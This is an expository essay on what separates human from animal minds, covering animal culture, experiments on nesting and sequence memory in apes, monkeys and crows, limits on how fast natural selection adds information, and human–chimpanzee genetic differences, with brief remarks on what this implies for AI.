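Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and their colleagues built a puzzle box for bumblebees. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned it nothing, and then push a red tab to reach sugar water. Colonies that had the box for up to 24 days never opened it. The researchers trained a few bees by adding a reward for the first step and later removing it. Five of fifteen untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from these demonstrators, without receiving the extra reward.

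Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues gave chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts if they fetched a ball, held open a drawer and put the ball inside. In three months, none of 66 chimpanzees solved it. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and over the next two months fourteen others learned the skill.

These results undermine the claim that animals can learn from others only what they could have worked out for themselves. But people invented both solutions and taught them to the first animals. Cultural accumulation also requires a member of the group to make the improvements, and neither experiment tested whether the animals could do this.

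Wild chimpanzees may provide some evidence of it. Cassandra Gunasekaram, Andrea Migliano and their colleagues (2024) compared foraging behaviour with genetic evidence of past migration at 35 sites across Africa. Populations that had exchanged migrants were more likely to share complex tool sets, in which a chimpanzee might use a stout stick to open an underground termite nest and a thin one to fish the termites out. Simple tools and techniques without tools showed no clear link. Migrating females may have spread the complex techniques, as one would expect if these are hard to invent twice. However, this is a correlation, and nobody watched the tool sets develop. Connected populations may also share tool sets because they live in similar habitats.

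Humpback whale songs also become more complex over time and spread between groups, according to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, therefore reject both accumulation and accurate transmission as the dividing line. They argue that human culture is distinct because the range of things it can produce has no apparent limit. Whales can make their songs more elaborate, while people went from stone blades to sewing, law and microscopes.

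This describes the difference well, but the difference still needs a psychological explanation. Morgan suggests that animals may have trouble imagining long sequences of actions or the smaller goals within a larger one. If so, the limit on animal culture comes from individual minds after all. Other animals might have less capacity, as Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect, or they might lack an ability to combine ideas.

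### Can a small population lose its technology?

If a society's skills depend on the size of its collective brain, a small, isolated population should lose some of them. Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there with a tool kit of about two dozen items. Their ancestors had stopped making bone tools roughly 3,500 years ago and had stopped eating fish with scales a little before that.

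In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount α, but they vary with a spread β, and a few turn out better. In each generation, skill changes on average by

Δ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of learners. The logarithm appears because a larger group is more likely to include an unusually good copy. Skill holds steady when N = e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, a population of about 600 is enough to maintain the skill. For a harder skill, with α nine times β, it takes about 4,500. A population that shrinks from 5,000 to 4,000 would therefore slowly lose the harder skill and keep the easier one.

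Critics doubt both the model and the history. Krist Vaesen and his colleagues, in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), object that people in hunter-gatherer societies learn many skills from their parents and don't seek out the best expert. If each child copies only a parent, the term with N disappears and population size has no effect. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their environment. People tend to make more elaborate tools where food is seasonal and failing to get it is dangerous, but Tasmania's coast offered shellfish and seals. On this reading, the Tasmanians may have given up fishing because gathering or hunting other food was a better use of their time.

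Evidence from outside Tasmania is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones, though their study compared only ten societies. Among North American hunter-gatherers, the environment seems to predict tool kits better than population does. Maxime Derex and his colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving the complicated net. Group size can therefore affect what people retain, at least when they can all see each other's work. Tasmania is a poor test because it is a single case in which isolation, climate and diet all changed.

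### Inheriting knowledge and adding to it

If culture made most of the difference, a machine that learns from text acquires much of humanity's accumulated knowledge without having to rediscover it. Some researchers therefore see large language models as a technology for passing on culture, like printing. The machine may not need shared intentionality to learn this way, because people who write textbooks already explain things for readers they don't know.

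*Limits to Learning* argues that additions to the stock of knowledge come mainly from trial and error in the real world, however clever the learner is. It poses a choice between having an IQ of 200 and having immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years. It accepts that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, surpassed within days what humans had learned over centuries of play, but attributes this to the unlimited data the program could generate by playing against itself.

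How far this limits AI depends on how much of science resembles Go. Parts of mathematics and programming do, because a computer can check a proof or run the code. A drug trial needs patients and months of waiting, and a faster mind can't shorten that wait much. A machine might advance quickly in some fields but slowly in those that need laboratories and instruments. This is also a reason to doubt that a lone system would suddenly leap ahead in everything.

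The collective-brain theory suggests that many cooperating agents would add to knowledge faster than one. Unlike people's skills, a trained network can be copied exactly, so α in Henrich's formula is zero and even a tiny population would lose nothing. But exact copies don't vary, so β is also zero and skill never improves. To get more out of a thousand copies than out of one, designers would have to make them try different things, test the results, and pass on whatever worked.

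## Does the gap close when apes get symbols, training and lighter memory demands?

Apes usually do worse than people at comparing relations, building nested structures and remembering sequences, which is consistent with every theory described so far. The theories differ in what they predict when an experimenter helps. If apes merely have less information capacity, they should partly succeed when given fewer items, a symbol for a complicated idea or a few thousand extra trials. If they lack a mechanism, no amount of help with memory should make a difference.

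Cantlon and Piantadosi report that when experimenters burden adults' memory, the adults start to base analogies on how objects look instead of how they are related, much as apes and young children do. This shows that relational reasoning takes memory, but Penn and his co-authors could accept that, since a special mechanism might need memory too. Tests of whether apes improve when given help are more informative.

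### Tokens for "same" and "different"

The psychologist David Premack thought that chimpanzees needed language training to label relations, for example by choosing a yellow rectangle when two objects are the same and a red one when they are different. Colombo and Scarf reply that monkeys can do this without language training.

The tokens do seem to help with a harder task, relational match-to-sample, in which the animal matches one pair of objects to another pair that has the same relation. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" mastered it more easily than chimpanzees that hadn't. Words help young children with it too. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that symbols increase the capacity of any species, because a symbol represents a relation as a single item, which takes up less memory.

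Ordinary matching, which pigeons can learn, could also explain this result. A chimpanzee that has learned to pick the yellow rectangle for identical objects may think of that rectangle when it sees the sample, and again when it sees the correct pair. It then only has to match yellow with yellow. The token would have replaced the relation with an object, so the chimpanzee would never have compared two relations. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that words may do much the same for people.

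Training may also just show the learner what to look for. *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (Reindl, Seed and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which four-year-olds passed the relational task after practising a simpler matching task, without anyone naming the relation. The children could evidently see the relation already, but hadn't realised it mattered. The same may be true of the three orangutans and the gorilla that passed without symbol training.

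Crows can do relational matching as well. Anna Smirnova and her colleagues first taught two hooded crows to match cards by colour, shape or number. The crows then did well on relational trials without having been trained on them. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute such results to the density of neurons in crows' brains, which is similar to that in monkeys' brains, and add that apes learn the task more readily than crows. This is what one would expect if general capacity matters. But relational matching with pairs has the same weakness in crows as in apes, because an animal can pass by judging how varied each display is.

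### Nested brackets

In "the mouse the cat chased ran", one clause sits inside another, so the listener has to remember "the mouse" until they hear "ran". Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of nesting without words in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*. They studied 10 American students, 50 American children aged three to five, 37 adults from the Tsimane' (an indigenous people of Bolivia) and three rhesus macaques.

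Participants saw four brackets in random places and learned to touch them in two fixed orders, { ( ) } and { [ ] }. They then saw the two inner pairs together for the first time. Any order earned a reward, so the test didn't teach them which to choose. Someone who had understood the nesting would choose ( [ ] ) or [ ( ) ]. Someone who had learned only that opening brackets come first would choose crossed orders such as ( [ ) ] as often as nested ones. Someone who relied on which brackets had followed each other in training would complete one pair and then the other, as in ( ) [ ].

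The table also includes two carrion crows that Liao, Brecht and colleagues later tested in the same way (*Recursive sequence generation in crows*, 2022). Random touching would produce a nested order in about 8 per cent of trials.

| Group | Nested, % of all test trials | Nested, % of nested and crossed trials |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 93 | at least 93 |
| Tsimane' adults | 63 | 74 |
| American children | 43 | 72 |
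| Macaques, first test | 26 | 48 |
| Macaques, after two more lists | 25 | 72 |
| Crows | 38 | 68 |

At first the macaques chose nested and crossed orders about equally often, as if they had learned only that opening brackets come first. This is hard to explain with a simple version of the capacity theory, because the macaques remembered the training lists at least as well as the children did but generalised from them differently. On the training lists mixed into the test, the macaques were right in 68 per cent of trials and the children in 60 per cent. The macaques had needed an average of 1,368 trials to learn each list.

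The experimenters then taught the macaques two more lists, which took about 1,800 trials each. Two of the three now clearly preferred nested orders to crossed ones, while the third completed one pair and then the other. Ferrigno and colleagues conclude that the ability to represent recursive sequences is not unique to humans. But as a group, the macaques produced nested orders no more often than before. Crossed orders fell from 50 of 180 trials to 19 of 200, partly because the third monkey had stopped producing either order. The two that preferred nested orders produced them in only about a third of their trials. In a final test with entirely unfamiliar brackets, only one of these two, Beyoncé, reliably preferred nested orders, producing 34 nested and 16 crossed.

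Two further results favour the capacity theory. Children who could repeat longer strings of numbers nested more often, whatever their age, though this accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation between them. Ferrigno and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how often participants touched a bracket they hadn't meant to. Without such slips, the children's lead over the macaques would shrink from 17 percentage points to 10. Part of the gap may therefore come from failures to carry out a plan. But the model doesn't separate lapses of memory from clumsy touches or moments of inattention, and most of the gap remains.

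### Can ordered memory explain the nesting?

The experimenters had put a border around every closing bracket to show which bracket of a pair came second. Arnaud Rey, a French psychologist, told Scientific American that the animals could simply have learned that bordered symbols come late.

That alone would produce as many crossed orders as nested ones, so the animals would need a second habit. They could have learned it in training, where a closing round bracket always followed an opening one. An animal could touch both opening brackets, then the usual partner of the second, then the remaining one. The result would be nested even if the animal knew nothing about nesting. To address this problem, Ferrigno and colleagues ended with brackets the monkeys had never seen. But the two brackets of a pair still looked alike, so Beyoncé could have picked the one that most resembled the last one she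 had touched.

The cognitive scientists Claudia Männel and Emiliano Zaccarella raised a different objection in Science News' *Monkeys may share a key grammar-related skill with humans*. They said that the phrases in a sentence are related in meaning, whereas these brackets are arbitrary symbols. This objection is less of a problem, because a test of structure alone has to leave meaning out.

The crows did better than the macaques on the first test, without extra lists, and about as well as the children. Liao and colleagues then trained them on lists of three pairs. In some of the new tests, each pair kept its trained position (inner, middle or outer), and the crows nested correctly in 65 per cent of trials. In others, two pairs that had held the same position appeared together, so the crows couldn't work out the order from the old positions. Their success rate fell to 31 per cent, so they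 had evidently relied heavily on remembered positions.

The crows' score of 31 per cent doesn't show that they understood nesting, even though random pecking would succeed in fewer than 1 per cent of these trials. A bird could peck the three opening brackets, then the partner of the last one, and then guess between the two brackets left. If it made no slips, it would be right at least half the time, which is more often than the crows were.

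Other work shows that monkeys can produce such orders after enough training. Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Production of Supra-regular Spatial Sequences by Macaque Monkeys*, trained macaques to produce mirror-image sequences of locations. A machine with a fixed number of memory states could not produce such sequences at every length. Researchers disagree about how the monkeys do it.

### Remembering what came first

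Some researchers think animals' main limitation is a poor memory for order. On this view, an animal that sees a green light followed by a red one keeps a separate trace of each, and both fade. The red trace is stronger because it is fresher, but the animal has no record that green came first. An earlier analysis of more than 100 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals found that the animals confused sequences in the ways this view predicts, and some of these confusions persisted after thousands of trials.

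That evidence didn't include great apes, so Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, tested four male bonobos. A screen showed one colour for a second and then, after a short gap, the same colour or another. The bonobo had to press the left button after blue then yellow, for example, and the right button after yellow then blue or the same colour twice. Each bonobo did at least 2,300 trials, but none learned to tell the two orders apart. Five students solved a very similar task almost immediately.

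One of the four was Kanzi, the bonobo who had carried out hundreds of unfamiliar spoken requests. Every spoken word is a sequence of sounds, so it is hard to believe that he had no memory for order. He was 39 when he took this test, and age may have affected his memory. He may also not have realised that the order of the colours mattered.

Reindl and colleagues tried to make the importance of order obvious. An experimenter put a ball of paper towel and a piece of food into an upright, opaque tube on top of a box. If the towel went in first, it blocked the tube and the food stayed on top. If the food went in first, it fell through into the box. The chimpanzee could point to the tube or settle for a less attractive treat elsewhere. In one version, the experimenter then turned the tube over and any food still inside fell out. In the other, the food came from a separate container, so its connection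 with the tube was arbitrary.

One chimpanzee, Masindi, passed the first version after 324 trials, far fewer than the bonobos had completed without passing. This is encouraging but slight evidence, since none of the other four chimpanzees tested on that version passed. Only two chimpanzees reached the test in the arbitrary version, and neither finished it, so nobody knows whether the obvious cause in the first version helped. Reindl and colleagues acknowledge that their task also demanded a lot of self-control and working memory.

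Their results with 239 children are more revealing, because without the visible cause, children found the task difficult until they were ten or eleven. A seven-year-old who fails can still tell a story and put on socks before shoes, so her failure can't mean that she is unable to remember order. A bonobo's failure therefore shows little about its memory either. *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (2025) also disputes how much poor sequence memory could explain, arguing that mammals and birds run mental simulations, which animals with a severe limit on sequences supposedly couldn't do.

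### What Ayumu's memory shows

Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, became famous in 2007 for a memory test in which he seemed to outperform humans. Numerals appeared on a touchscreen and were then covered by white squares, which he had to touch in the order of the numerals they hid. When five numerals were shown for about a fifth of a second, he was right in roughly 80 per cent of trials, compared with about 40 per cent for university students.

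But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. When Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice, they became about as accurate as Ayumu. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, practice in one study of chimpanzees consisted of four sessions a week for a year, with 50 trials in each, or about 10,000 trials.

Lind and colleagues point out that the numerals all appear at once, so the task is closer to remembering a picture and doesn't test memory for a sequence of events. Even so, the result is a problem for any theory that predicts a similar human advantage on every kind of memory. In the card game in which players turn over two cards at a time to find matching pairs, chimpanzees and macaques could keep track of fewer than four cards, while people could keep track of twelve. A chimpanzee's memory may be nearly as good as a person's for a brief glimpse of a screen and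 much worse for information it has to collect over several turns. Cantlon and Piantadosi would need to explain why a general increase in capacity helps so unevenly.

### Changing one's mind and pretending

Two recent studies gave apes tasks that seem to require thinking about something they can't see. In 2025, Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and their colleagues hid food from chimpanzees in one of two boxes and gave them a clue about each box in turn. A strong clue might be a view of the food through a window, and a weak clue might be a rattle from inside the box. Chimpanzees who had chosen a box after a weak clue usually switched when a strong clue favoured the other. If the strong clue came first, they usually kept to their choice.

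The chimpanzees therefore weren't just following the latest clue. To test whether they followed only the strongest clue and forgot the rest, the researchers added a third box with no clue and took away the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees tended to choose the box with the weak clue, so they must have remembered that clue. In another control, they gave the rattle less weight after learning that a stone could have made it.

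A simpler explanation is that a chimpanzee keeps a rough score for each box and raises or lowers it with every clue. This accounts for most of the results without assuming that the chimpanzee thinks about evidence. The effect of the stone is harder to explain this way, because the stone changed the value of an earlier clue. Still, the chimpanzee might have learned that boxes with stones are disappointing. If it instead understood that the stone undermined the rattle as a sign of food, it was reasoning about how one fact bears on another, which Penn and his co-authors would find hard to accommodate.

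Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye tested whether Kanzi could follow pretence, and published the results in 2026, after Kanzi's death. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to empty one of them, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. About two thirds of the time, he chose the cup that still held pretend juice. He might have believed that the juice was real, so a second experiment let him choose between real and pretend juice, and he usually took the real juice. He also succeeded in a version with pretend grapes.

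These controls make it unlikely that Kanzi was simply fooled. But he could have avoided the cup that the experimenter had just tipped up because he knew that tipped cups are usually empty, without imagining any juice. If he did imagine the juice, this supports the view that apes share at least the beginnings of pretence. It can't show whether his symbols made the difference, because he was a single animal with decades of experience of both people and symbols. To find out, researchers would have to give untrained bonobos a version of the test that needs no spoken questions.

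### How to tell a weak ability from a trick

Nearly every success above can be explained as either an imperfect ability or a learned trick. A chimpanzee that passes a relational task may be comparing relations, though poorly, or it may be matching tokens it remembers. A crow may understand nesting but lose its place, or it may have learned where each bracket goes. Researchers who already believe in continuity tend to prefer the first kind of explanation, and those who believe in a missing mechanism tend to prefer the second. Success rates alone can't show which is right, because both can produce the same score.

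People use tricks as well. In older experiments, volunteers heard strings of syllables in which a run of one type preceded an equally long run of another, and they seemed to learn the nested pattern. Ferrigno and colleagues describe follow-up studies in which people failed to notice when syllables were paired wrongly, so they had probably just counted. A fair experiment therefore has to give people and animals the same test and compare where each begins to fail.

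The bracket task could become such an experiment if it used longer sequences. After touching all the opening symbols, which it has already learned to do, a subject that understands nesting would try to close the pairs in reverse order. A subject using the trick would touch the partner of the last opening symbol and guess the rest. With n pairs, it would have n − 1 symbols left to guess, so its chance of getting the order right would be 1 in (n − 1)!, the number of ways to arrange them. A subject that understands nesting but gets each choice right only 85 per cent of the time would have a success rate of 0.85 to the power n − 1, because only one option remains for the last symbol.

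| Number of pairs | Trick, without slips | Nesting, with slips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 85% |
| 3 | 50% | 72% |
| 4 | 17% | 61% |
| 5 | 4% | 52% |

With two pairs, the trick does better than an imperfect grasp of nesting, so the original task can't distinguish the two. With four pairs, the difference is large. The symbols should have no borders and partners should not look alike, so that subjects first have to learn which symbols belong together. The test should then use pairs that have never appeared in the same list, and reward every order.

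An ape with a small memory might understand nesting and still fail at four pairs. To allow for this, the experimenter could display the opening symbols in the order the ape touched them. An ape that understood nesting would then have much less to remember and should improve at once, while one that relied on the trick should go on guessing because the display wouldn't help it. The improvement would have to come without further training, which might teach the ape a new trick, such as reading the display backwards.

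A second group should learn crossed orders, in which the pairs close in the same order as they opened. Ferrigno and Carey, in *The representation of recursive center-embedded and cross-serial sequences in children and adults*, compare nested and crossed orders to find out whether people use a memory in which the last item in is the first one out. Such a memory should make nested orders easier than crossed ones, although both involve the same number of symbols. If apes found both equally easy, they would more likely be remembering positions. If they found nested orders easier, coped with new pairs and did better when the display reduced the demands on their memory, it would be hard to argue that they lack the mechanism for nesting.

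## How much did natural selection add after the split from chimpanzees?

Natural selection had six to seven million years to turn an ape's mind into a human one, little more than 1 per cent of the time since the first vertebrates appeared. Several AI researchers and philosophers infer from this that the change was small, and that engineers who understood an animal's mind would be close to general AI. Geneticists can partly check whether the change was small, but even a small change might be hard to engineer.

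### Reasons to think the last step was small

The roboticist Rodney Brooks noted in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, whereas people have been writing for only about 5,000 years. He concluded that reasoning, language and expert knowledge are fairly simple once an animal can move about, sense its surroundings and stay alive. He therefore built robots that reacted directly to what they sensed, with almost no internal description of the world.

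Another roboticist, Hans Moravec, gives a similar history in *Ripples and Puddles*. People invented procedures such as bookkeeping within the last ten thousand years, relying on instincts that hominids had evolved over several million years. Those instincts relied on far older mechanisms for perception and movement. Moravec uses this history to explain why it was easier to program computers to play board games than to give them the skills of a one-year-old. Human brains are bad at arithmetic, so it feels harder than seeing, which selection has been improving for hundreds of millions of years.

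Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a machine by reward), told Dwarkesh Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence (*Richard Sutton*, 2025). He called language a small veneer. In his view, all animals learn by trying things and by predicting what will happen next. When Patel raised Henrich's theory of culture, Sutton accepted it but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error. Patel objected that no other animal makes semiconductors, so anyone who wants to build a machine that can make them should study what makes people different. They could both be right, because a small addition to an animal's mind can have enormous effects.

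The physicist David Deutsch thinks human intelligence differs in kind from that of other animals, but that the difference is small. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that only people can create new explanations. He reasons that since apes lack this ability, the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. Deutsch infers that AI researchers may be missing a single idea, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

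Deutsch thinks humans differ from apes in their software. He regards the brain as a general-purpose computer that can run any program another computer can, given enough time and memory. He told Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that someone could in principle give an ape a fully human intellect by rewiring its brain neuron by neuron, although this would be highly immoral. He was more impressed by the programs animals already have. A wolf can chase a rabbit through a pattern of trees it has never seen because its genes contain a vast amount of knowledge, and he thinks telling a scary story about a wolf takes much less programming.

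It is hard to test whether a machine has the ability Deutsch means, because he thinks people are distinctive in choosing which problems matter to them. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he agreed to one test proposed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, in which a future model would have to solve quantum gravity and explain why it had chosen that problem.

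Alex Zhu, who has written about how soon general AI might arrive, argues that language was the decisive step and that scale explains most of the other differences. He doubts that language required many new mental mechanisms. Apes and a parrot have learned simple symbolic communication without having evolved for it, and neural networks pick up much of grammar through general learning. He adds that a few people's mathematical abilities look different in kind from everyone else's, although all people have nearly the same genes.

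If the step was so easy, it is odd that only one living species took it. Zhu suggests that the first species to master language becomes dominant so quickly that a second has no time to appear. This might explain why no other ape has a full language, but it doesn't explain why no bird has even a small fraction of one, since a small bird with language would probably not have become dominant. Brooks's argument has the same problem, because vertebrates could see and move for hundreds of millions of years before any of them did algebra. An ability may appear late because it needs a rare combination of circumstances, even if it is simple once those circumstances exist.

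### The speed limit on selection

Some theorists have tried to convert the time available into an amount of information, measured in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) starts from the number of offspring. If two parents have sixteen children and the population stays the same size, only two of the children go on to reproduce. Selecting one child in eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With four children it takes 1 bit, which Yudkowsky considers about right for mammals. That bit is the total for all the genes under selection in the whole population.

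Robert Worden derived a stricter limit in 1995. According to his restatement in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), the genetic information expressed in one part of a species' makeup can typically grow by only a small fraction of a bit per generation.

At 25 years per generation, there have been 12,000 generations in the 300,000 years since the oldest known *Homo sapiens*. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes, in that time. There have been roughly 250,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, which allows about 31 kilobytes, or the plain text of a 5,000-word article. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or 775 megabytes.

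Much of the 31 kilobytes would have gone to things other than intelligence. Many deaths have nothing to do with genes, and selection must keep removing harmful mutations just to preserve what a species already has. Lancaster also points out that reproductive organs and immune cells are probably under much stronger selection than the brain.

If this limit held, selection could not have added a long new program to the human brain. But the limit wouldn't rule out a new mechanism, because a mechanism can be short. For example, programmers have written interpreters for recursive programming languages that take up less than a kilobyte.

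The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sexual reproduction greatly raises the limit on how much information selection can add. Without sex, a gene succeeds or fails along with all the other genes in the same body, and selection adds roughly one bit per generation. Sex shuffles genes into new combinations, so selection can improve many of them at once.

In MacKay's model, a genome has G sites, each with a better and a worse variant, and f is the share of sites that have the better one. In every generation, only the half of the offspring with the most better variants survive. The average genome then gains about

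0.62 √(G f(1 − f))

better variants per generation. Suppose there are a million sites and half have the better variant at the start. The first generation gains about 310, and all million sites are right after some 2,500 generations. In general, it takes about 2.5√G generations to set G sites, so the amount of information selection can add grows with the square of the time.

| Period | Generations | At one bit per generation | In MacKay's model |
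|---|---|---|---|
| Since the oldest known *Homo sapiens* | 12,000 | 1.5 kilobytes | 2.8 megabytes |
| Since the split from chimpanzees | 250,000 | 31 kilobytes | no effective limit |

The second row has no effective limit because, under the formula, selection could set every letter of the genome in about 140,000 generations, which nobody thinks happened. The model assumes that useful variants are already common at every site, that each helps regardless of the others, and that luck plays no part in who survives. Real populations may wait thousands of generations for a useful mutation and then lose it by chance. MacKay's ceiling is therefore far higher than human ancestors are likely to have reached.

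Worden doesn't accept that sex removes his limit. He says his original derivation already included sex, and he defended the result against MacKay in 2022. Worden and MacKay are partly measuring different things. Worden measures how tightly a population's traits cluster on a few of their possible values, while MacKay counts useful variants in the genome. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a computer simulation did not seem to agree with the part of Yudkowsky's argument that relies on Worden. Population geneticists have since linked the rate to population size and to how much individuals differ in fitness, which makes a single figure for all mammals hard to defend. The 31 kilobytes show how short the human addition could have been, but they are not a reliable estimate of its length.

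### What changed in the genome

Counting the differences between genomes avoids these theoretical disputes. Lancaster puts the divergence between humans and other apes at about 4 per cent. This includes more than 35 million single-letter differences, plus insertions, deletions and other rearrangements that affect over 90 million letters. If half the single-letter changes happened on the human line, a compressed list of them would take about 23 megabytes. That is more than 700 times the 31 kilobytes, but most of these changes probably spread by chance and have no noticeable effect.

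The nearly complete ape genomes that Yoo and colleagues published in 2025 make the genetic gap between people and chimpanzees look wider. The team found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome doesn't line up one-to-one with another's. The familiar figure of almost 99 per cent shared DNA between people and chimpanzees covers only the letters that do line up. Much of the DNA that doesn't is repetitive and changes quickly without obvious effects. Still, new genes often arise when a stretch of DNA is duplicated, so some of these regions may matter.

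One such duplication is among the best candidates for a change that enlarged the brain. Humans have three working copies of the gene *NOTCH2NL*, while other apes have only a nonfunctional version. In the embryo, the gene keeps the cells that will become neurons dividing. When researchers disabled two of the copies in human brain tissue grown in a dish, these cells turned into neurons too early. The copies lie in a region of chromosome 1 that some people lack and others have twice. Heads are abnormally small in 72 per cent of people who lack the region and abnormally large in 42 per cent of those who have it twice. The region also contains other genes, so *NOTCH2NL* may not be responsible for all of the difference in head size.

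A second candidate is a stretch of DNA that controls the gene *FZD8*. Researchers gave mice extra *FZD8* under the control of the human version of this stretch. The founder cells divided more, and the cortex grew slightly larger.

There is much less evidence for a new kind of component. Lancaster reports that a comparison of primate brains found no type of neuron that only humans have, and that the layers of the human cortex are like those of other great apes. Humans seem to have more of the same repeating modules. Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect this, but comparing cell types could easily miss a new mechanism, because ordinary neurons can form a new circuit. Thousands of short stretches of DNA that barely changed in other animals changed a lot in humans. In laboratory tests of human and chimpanzee DNA, 30 to 60 per cent of the regions examined differed in activity, and researchers don't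 know what most of them do.

The history of *FOXP2* shows the risk of basing a theory of language on one gene. In 2001, geneticists traced severe speech difficulties in a British family to a mutation in this gene. A year later, Wolfgang Enard, Svante Pääbo and their colleagues reported that the human protein differs from the chimpanzee's in two amino acids. They estimated from genetic variation among living people that the human version had spread within the last 200,000 years, which seemed to fit a recent and sudden origin of language.

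But Neanderthals had the same two changes. In 2018, Elizabeth Atkinson, Brenna Henn and their colleagues studied a larger, more diverse sample of people and found no sign that the gene had recently spread through selection. The earlier result seems to have come from the choice of people in that study's sample. *FOXP2* still matters for speech. Lancaster mentions changes around it that all living humans share and Neanderthals lack, but she calls their link to language correlative.

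Another candidate, *NOVA1*, has some experimental support. The gene affects how neurons edit the messages copied from many other genes. Almost everyone alive has a version that differs by one building block from the version Neanderthals and Denisovans had. In 2025, Yoko Tajima, Robert Darnell and their colleagues gave mice the human version. Pups separated from their mothers called differently, and so did adult males courting females. This shows that the change affects vocal behaviour in mice, which a pattern in DNA alone could not show. But many mutations might alter a mouse's calls, and altered calls don't show that the change contributed to grammar in humans.

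### When language and signs appeared

Genes can also help date language indirectly. Shigeru Miyagawa, Ian Tattersall and their colleagues reviewed fifteen genetic studies in 2025 and concluded that *Homo sapiens* first divided into lasting separate populations about 135,000 years ago. Every human population has language, and all languages seem to have the same basic design. The simplest explanation is that people had the capacity for language before they divided.

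This gives only a latest date for the capacity, which could have appeared 140,000 or a million years ago. If the argument is right, it rules out the later part of the range that supporters of Merge usually give, which extends to 60,000 years ago. However, if the populations continued to exchange migrants, a later mutation could have reached all of them. Some geneticists also put the first division more than 200,000 years ago, which would make language older still.

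Archaeologists can date carved signs more directly. Bentz and Dutkiewicz (2026), in *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, studied 260 objects from caves in south-western Germany, including tools, flutes and ivory figurines. People carved more than 3,000 lines, dots, crosses and other signs into them between 43,000 and 34,000 years ago. The researchers measured how varied and repetitive the sequences of signs were, then compared them with modern writing and with protocuneiform, a notation that people in Mesopotamia pressed into clay tablets before they had full writing.

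Computer classifiers could distinguish the cave signs from modern writing almost perfectly, but not reliably from the earliest protocuneiform (about 3500 to 3350 BC). The carvers also followed conventions. They put crosses on horses, mammoths and tools but never on human figures, and dots on human figures and big cats but never on tools. The choice can't have depended on the material, because they carved figurines and some tools from ivory.

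The resemblance to protocuneiform is less impressive than it sounds because 39 of the 47 signs on the earliest tablets were numerals, so the study largely compares rows of notches with rows of number marks. Bentz and Dutkiewicz say the cave signs were not writing, because the carvers repeated the same sign far more often than happens in any written language. Classifying the signs also required some judgement. When other researchers made their own classifications, they agreed in 91 to 94 per cent of cases, but after correcting for chance, agreement was between 0.29 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

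The cave signs became no more complex over about 10,000 years, then disappeared. In Mesopotamia, the number of signs rose from 47 to 838 within a few centuries, and within a thousand years scribes could represent spoken Sumerian. Bentz and Dutkiewicz attribute this to a growing economy that needed records and record-keepers. No one thinks a genetic change caused it, so a sign system is evidence of when people used an ability that may be far older. Neanderthals also made regular cuts on bones 70,000 to 40,000 years ago, and these may have recorded numbers.

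Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), argues from such long periods without progress that the human brain evolved to preserve cultural knowledge. If selection had favoured inventive people, he writes, progress should have taken off as soon as anyone could think. But for hundreds of thousands of years a typical person never lived to benefit from any progress. In his view the ability to innovate came with the ability to preserve knowledge, because someone copying a complicated skill has to guess what each action is for. Science would then have needed no genetic change of its own.

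This is an attractive explanation of how people came to have abilities their ancestors had no use for. But copying doesn't always require understanding, as the recipe for bitter cassava shows. Deutsch also thinks that prehistoric societies must have trained their children to fear new ideas, but he gives no archaeological evidence for this. Small, scattered populations could also explain the lack of progress, though he doubts that population has ever been the most important factor.

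### A short patch for a long program

Even if the genetic change was tiny, an engineer who can't build an ape's brain learns little from it about how much work is left. The difference between human and chimpanzee DNA measures only how much it takes to make a human brain from an ape's. A software patch of a few kilobytes can add a feature to a program of several gigabytes because it uses what is already there, and it does nothing without the program. Similarly, *NOTCH2NL* needs very little DNA to keep founder cells dividing for longer, but this is useful only in an embryo that can already turn the extra cells into neurons and connect them.

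Deutsch could reply that the human program hardly depends on the ape's, so engineers could write it from scratch. This may be true, but the number of DNA differences is no evidence for it. A person telling a story about a wolf uses memory, vision and fear, which apes also have, and a program for storytelling might be short only because it can rely on them.

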